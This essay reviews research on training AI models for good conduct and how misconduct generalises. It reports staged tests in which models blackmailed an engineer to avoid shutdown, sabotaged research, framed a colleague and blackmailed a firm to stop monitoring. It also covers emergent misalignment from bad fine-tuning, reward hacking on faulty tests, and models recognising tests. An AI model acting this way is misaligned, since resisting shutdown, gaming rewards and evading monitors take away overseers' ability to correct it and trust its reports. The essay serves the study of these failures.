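An assistant also has to behave well in situations that its training prompts didn't cover. It should not deceive its users, sabotage their work or help with serious harm. An assistant that handles 99% of requests well is still unacceptable if it blackmails someone in the other 1%. Researchers therefore test conduct with staged scenarios that give a model an opportunity and a reason to misbehave.

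In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several developers in fictional dilemmas. Some, including Anthropic's own Claude 4 models, blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' safety training had consisted of chats with a user, whereas the tests required the model to act by itself with tools. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that this difference largely caused the misbehaviour. Examples of good behaviour in chat are also consistent with an assistant that behaves well only in chat, so in the new setting the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI in the story a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

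### Refusals, reasons and advice

Training a model on good conduct in situations very similar to the test can still leave most of its misconduct in place. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, such as sabotaging a rival AI. They used SFT to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted the temptation. Its average rate of misconduct across three staged temptations (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

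The next version kept the same kind of scenario but changed how Claude wrote the answers. The researchers sampled the answers with added instructions about honesty, openness and leaving final decisions to people, then removed the instructions before training. The AI still resisted every temptation, but its answers now explained why. In a transcript made without the instructions, an AI that assesses damaged ships spends most of its answer on the threat to its goals before declining to sabotage its rival. In a transcript made with them, an AI says that changing some performance data would be falsifying records, and plans to object openly to the unfair measure. Training on the second kind of answer cut misconduct to about 3%.

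In the most efficient dataset, which was less like the test, a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network its automated defences should be able to disrupt without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, says the grid's operators and leadership should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct |
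|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, temptation resisted | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | (not given) | 19% |

On an automated assessment of many other kinds of misconduct, the model trained on advice also did better overall than the models trained on either amount of near-copies. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included near-copies, almost never committed blackmail in the test. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training included none, though the two models also differ in other ways.

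Claude drafted each answer in the advice data, then rewrote it while consulting the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a long document describing how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewriting, the advice data hardly helped, as the last row of the table shows. This complicates the earlier case for training a model on its own writing, because the model's unedited answers contain the conduct that the training is meant to change.

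It is less certain that the reasons themselves made the difference, because the added instructions and the rewriting could have improved the answers in other ways. A direct test would be to train a model on the same improved answers with the explanations deleted. Still, the selection account suggests why reasons might help. An AI may decline to sabotage a rival because it is honest or because it thinks the plan is risky, and an example that shows only the decision is consistent with either motive.

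The researchers also found that training worked better when the well-behaved answers followed an instruction to stop at nothing. The same account can explain this. Suppose a principled assistant behaves well 99% of the time with or without that instruction, while an unprincipled one behaves well 90% of the time without it and 20% with it. A good answer favours the principled assistant by only 1.1 to 1 without the instruction, but by about 5 to 1 with it.

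### Training on documents

Demonstrations are one way to change a model's predictions about how an AI will behave. Another is to train the model on new documents about AIs, using the ordinary text-prediction loss, before training it to answer users. Developers call this midtraining when it comes between pretraining and the later stages.

Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write articles, podcast transcripts and other documents about its constitution, as well as stories about AIs that behave admirably. A model trained on these documents and given some ordinary SFT on chats committed blackmail in 19% of tests, compared with 65% for a model trained without the documents, even though the stories were not about blackmail. About 12,000 of the stories showed characters setting healthy boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations, and adding these to the other documents reduced the rate of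 misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

The researchers also turned the documents into questions from a user and answers from the assistant. Models trained on these chats recalled the constitution less well and made up more about it than models trained on the documents. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that training an assistant to suddenly state unfamiliar facts may teach it to fabricate, much as Schulman argued about demonstrations in general. Even models trained on the documents gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

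*Model Spec Midtraining* (May 2026) examines how documents affect later training. According to Anthropic's summary, first teaching models the content of their specification improves how they generalise from alignment training. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes an example from the study in which the documents linked two unrelated traits, a preference for certain cheeses and pro-American values. Training the model in one of the traits then brought out the other. Documents can thus influence what a model learns from examples that fit more than one explanation, by changing the starting odds in the earlier formula.

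OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs choose well. A second copy got the same number in which AIs choose badly, and a third got none. All three then had SFT and RL on mathematics, programming and other reasoning questions, with no safety training.

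On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. In chats, the models trained on good and bad examples usually scored about the same, and both did as well as or better than the model trained without the documents. In tests with tool use, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. On one test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the model trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. OpenAI's researchers suggest that training on either kind of example might make misconduct more salient and help the model learn from later RL.

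Anthropic, which got better results than OpenAI, used documents that were more varied in form. Many described Claude in particular, so later training of the assistant could build on a character the model had already learned. The amount of text does not explain the better results, since Anthropic's largest collection was about the same size as OpenAI's. Explaining the AIs' choices is not enough either, because OpenAI's documents also did that. OpenAI tested only one existing collection of documents, and its researchers say that others might generalise better.

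### Conduct training with RL

The two studies also differ in the RL that followed the documents. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on documents, and gave all four the same RL. The benefit of the documents lasted throughout the RL. But this was an easier test than OpenAI's, because the RL rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's RL rewarded correct answers on other subjects.

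*Teaching Claude Why* says little about whether SFT or RL teaches conduct better. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments with SFT because it was faster. They report "similar effects" from using the same prompts in RL with suitable rewards, but give no figures. This suggests that the choice of prompts matters under both methods. The comparison between near-copies and advice would be worth repeating in RL.

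The researchers also tested the effect of prompt variety in RL. The original prompts mostly contained a harmful request with a short standing instruction or none. The researchers kept the requests but added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. When training included some of these prompts, scores on the staged temptations improved slightly but significantly faster. The training still involved no tool use, so part of what the model had to learn was that the same standards apply when tools are present. Varying the action names had a similar effect in Lin and colleagues' work on SFT with puzzles.

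### Bad lessons that spread

Narrow training can also teach bad conduct. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. Neither the user nor the assistant mentioned the flaws. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This is called emergent misalignment. A model trained on secure code did not show it.

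In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that bad examples other than code can also cause broad misconduct. They fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on 6,000 wrong answers in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and every dataset had this effect. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, its first suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misconduct than obviously wrong ones, so the bad examples that are hardest to spot may do the most harm.

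Reinforcement learning (RL) can also make a model broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers about health, law, cars or code. In many of these runs the model became broadly misaligned, even though it received only a numerical reward and had no written bad answers to copy. The effect was much stronger in a version of o3-mini that had never had safety training, whereas safety training made little difference when GPT-4o was trained with supervised fine-tuning. This may be because RL trains a model on its own answers, so its earlier behaviour matters more, but the two methods were tested on different models.

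Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o for patterns of activity that had grown stronger after the bad SFT. One, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misconduct, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced misconduct. Some of the RL models' chains of thought also mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona". These results are good evidence for the selection account, because the feature existed before the bad training and affects behaviour across many topics.

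It is still unclear why training selects a bad character instead of a bad habit confined to code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes one proposal, that general misalignment is a more stable solution with a lower loss than misalignment in one subject. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers have tested the competing explanations on different data and models, so nobody can yet choose between them. It also cites evidence that measured rates of misalignment change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

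### When the misconduct appears

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested models repeatedly during fine-tuning and found that broad misconduct appeared late, after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Stopping early avoided the misconduct and kept an average of 93% of their task performance. With medical data, stopping early worked in only 67% of cases, because the narrow lesson and the broad misconduct were harder to separate.

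Bad conduct, like good conduct, generalises more widely when the training data covers more subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that dividing a fixed amount of bad data among more subjects increased broad misconduct.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models on bad answers to one kind of request at a time. Each kind paired a subject (medicine, finance or sport) with a task (advice, tutoring, criticism or summarising). Misconduct carried over more to other subjects with the same task than to other tasks in the same subject. Training on bad medical advice, for example, affected financial advice more than it affected medical summaries.

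Good conduct was easier to restore. Askin and colleagues trained each misaligned model on good answers from one combination, and almost any combination brought misconduct close to zero. Wang and colleagues repaired the model trained on insecure code with 35 updates of four examples each. Training it on secure code left 0.1% of its answers misaligned, and training it on good health advice left 0.5%. The models had already had extensive safety training, which is probably one reason a few examples were enough to restore good conduct. These results therefore don't show that a model without that training would learn good conduct as easily.

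### Misconduct that ordinary tests miss

Some of these repairs are less complete than they look. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chats. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, under 0.4% of its answers to the usual test questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25.0% when a standing instruction asked for answers formatted as Python strings, which resemble the training data. With the same instruction, the rate was still 22.3% when insecure code made up 20% of the examples.

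The same pattern appeared with recipes. GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. It then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when asked what to do when bored on a fishing trip, but never when the question was about a road trip. The examples fit an assistant that behaves badly only when fish are involved, and the model learned that distinction.

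Training on good examples afterwards worked better. GPT-4o trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful chats gave misaligned answers to only 0.41% of the questions in the code-like format, though this was about ten times its rate on the ordinary versions.

Models trained on prompts that openly ask for insecure code, for example to teach a class, were earlier found to stay aligned, but they can still give misaligned answers when test questions resemble the training prompts. When Dubiński and colleagues reworded the test questions to mention preparing class materials, GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time, so the effect doesn't appear in every model.

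It also mattered whether the training answers came from the model itself or from another model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, under an instruction that described a model doing so. When tested with the same instruction, the model misbehaved on 11.6% of unrelated questions after training on its own wrong answers, and on 21.6% after training on Qwen3-32B's. Training on a model's own answers also reduced misbehaviour in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B.

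### Learning to cheat for reward

In these experiments, researchers chose bad answers on purpose, but RL can also teach misconduct unintentionally. A model may find a way to earn the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on programming tasks could lead to much wider misconduct. They told a model about possible cheats, either in its prompt or through training on documents, then used RL to train it on coding tasks on which the cheats worked, taken from Anthropic's production training. According to Jose and Stastny, the resulting models sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims.

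In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute, using open models. They used programming problems that models could cheat on in three ways. In one version, the prompt described the cheats and included a request not to use them, but most models learned to use them anyway. In another, the prompts did not mention the cheats, but the models had already been trained on about 70,000 documents describing them.

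The table shows every document-version run that learned to cheat. In the test of whether the model will frame a colleague, it works for a trading firm and can expand its own role by inventing a violation by a human manager. In the monitoring test, it can use blackmail to stop the firm from installing a system that would detect misconduct.

| Model and run | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting monitoring |
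|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Framing a colleague accounts for 10.8 of the 12.8 points in the first row, so the misconduct was serious but not very broad. The larger model misbehaved significantly more than a copy that went through the same RL with the cheats disabled. The evidence for the smaller model is weaker because its comparison copy had also become slightly worse. OpenAI's two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, never learned to cheat from the documents alone. Both learned to cheat when the prompts also described the cheats, but the larger one misbehaved less than before.

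A KL penalty did not clearly reduce misconduct. In two of the worst runs with the cheats in the prompt, the 7B model averaged 4.0% misconduct without the penalty and 4.3% with it. With the 32B model, the penalty was associated with chains of thought that did not mention the cheat the model then used.

Jose and Stastny found a more consistent effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with faulty tests, so a correct program would fail and only cheating would pass. After 24 GRPO updates, the models that had learned to cheat cheated nearly every time, and their misconduct had risen along with the cheating. When the researchers told the model during RL that cheating was acceptable, it cheated just as much, but its misconduct stayed close to the level of models that never cheated. This resembles the effect of asking openly for insecure code. MacDiarmid and colleagues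 had found the same benefit, but Golechha and colleagues had not.

Jose and Stastny then tried to produce this protection by training the model on 56,000 documents, or about 200 million tokens, that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model came to describe cheating favourably, even when challenged, and rated its own cheating as more acceptable. Yet RL then made the model's conduct worse. On a combined misconduct score from 0 to 1, runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without them. Some of this difference existed before RL, but the runs with documents still scored higher when Jose and Stastny excluded the test responsible for most of that earlier difference.

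Documents did succeed in linking cheating to judging actions by their consequences. After RL taught the model to cheat, it judged actions this way more often. RL without the documents had not had this effect. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break one formed in pretraining. If so, a model's answers about its values are a poor guide to what it will learn from further training.

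Training a model to cheat does not always lead to broad misconduct. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks, it scored 0% on their main test of misconduct, though it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that cheating itself carried over strongly to new kinds of task. Wider misconduct seems to depend on the model, the prompts and what the model already associates with cheating.

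### Whether imitation is safer

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RL from human feedback, has given a reason to think imitation is safer than RL. An imitator will not deliberately do something its demonstrator would not do, whereas RL may find creative and harmful ways to get reward.

For prompts from the same source as the demonstrations, the argument can be made precise. Suppose the demonstrator never takes some harmful action and the trained model takes it with probability $q$. The Hellinger distance between them then satisfies

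$$q \le D_H^2\big(P_{\hat\pi}, P_{\pi^*}\big)$$

so the closer the imitation, the rarer the harmful action must be.

RL sets no such limit. Suppose a cheat has a probability of one in a million before RL and scores 1 point more than any honest answer. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.05$, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the cheat by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so the model would cheat about 485 times for every honest answer. But the model would first have to find the cheat, which would appear in only about one in 125,000 groups of eight rollouts. The hints and documents in the cheating experiments made the cheats much easier to find.

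One reply is that people have vices too, and a base model has learned to imitate all kinds of writers. In emergent misalignment, for example, SFT on demonstrations of insecure code led to praise for Nazis, although the demonstrations contained none. The bound does not rule this out, because questions about politics do not come from the same source as programming requests. On political questions, the model fills in what a character similar to the demonstrator might write, instead of copying the demonstrator.

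A model can also learn the wrong goal without any reward. Gopher, an early DeepMind language model, was given worked arithmetic examples in which it had to ask for the values of unknown numbers. It then asked needless questions about problems that had no unknowns. The examples had paired asking questions with solving the problem, so they did not show which was the goal.

The argument also depends on who the demonstrator is. Much SFT data now comes from models trained with RL, and a student that learns from such a model can pick up its faults. Askin and colleagues tested a related danger. They made a misaligned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, collected its answers to harmless prompts, filtered out anything misaligned, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. On the tests, the original model misbehaved 6.7% of the time, the misaligned teacher 83.3%, and the student trained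 by SFT 57.6%.

Letting the student write its own answers did not help. It still misbehaved 67.2% of the time when the teacher only scored each token. On-policy data does not protect a model's conduct from a bad source of scores, though it may protect the model's older abilities. The teacher and student began as the same model, so these results may not apply to a developer who copies an unrelated model. However, Askin and colleagues cite a similar result from Anthropic's cheating study, where removing the cheating episodes from the data did not eliminate the later misconduct.

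Christiano still points to a danger specific to RL, which is that it can discover harmful actions nobody demonstrated. This favours imitation most when the demonstrator is trustworthy and the new requests resemble the old ones. The harder cases in this section lack one or both conditions.

### Tests that a model recognises

All these measurements depend on a model behaving in a test as it would in real use. If a model recognises a test and behaves well for that reason, its score is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Suppose training leaves a model's rate of misconduct in real use at 22% but teaches it to recognise 86% of the tests, and it behaves perfectly in those. The measured rate would fall from 22% to about 3%, the same fall that Kutasov and colleagues found after adding ethical reasons.

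There is no evidence that this happened in their experiment. They used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios, so the models could not have read about them. The models could still have noticed that a scenario looked artificial. OpenAI's researchers say their study did not control for this, and that documents about AI misconduct might make models better at spotting tests instead of better behaved.

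If either RL or SFT teaches a model more about how researchers test it, the model's ability to recognise tests could also make the two methods appear to generalise differently when they do not. A better comparison would score cases where the model appears to suspect a test separately from the rest, and would include scenarios built from real use. Researchers continue to find problems when they try new scenarios. In July 2026, Anthropic published four case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI and coached whistleblowers.
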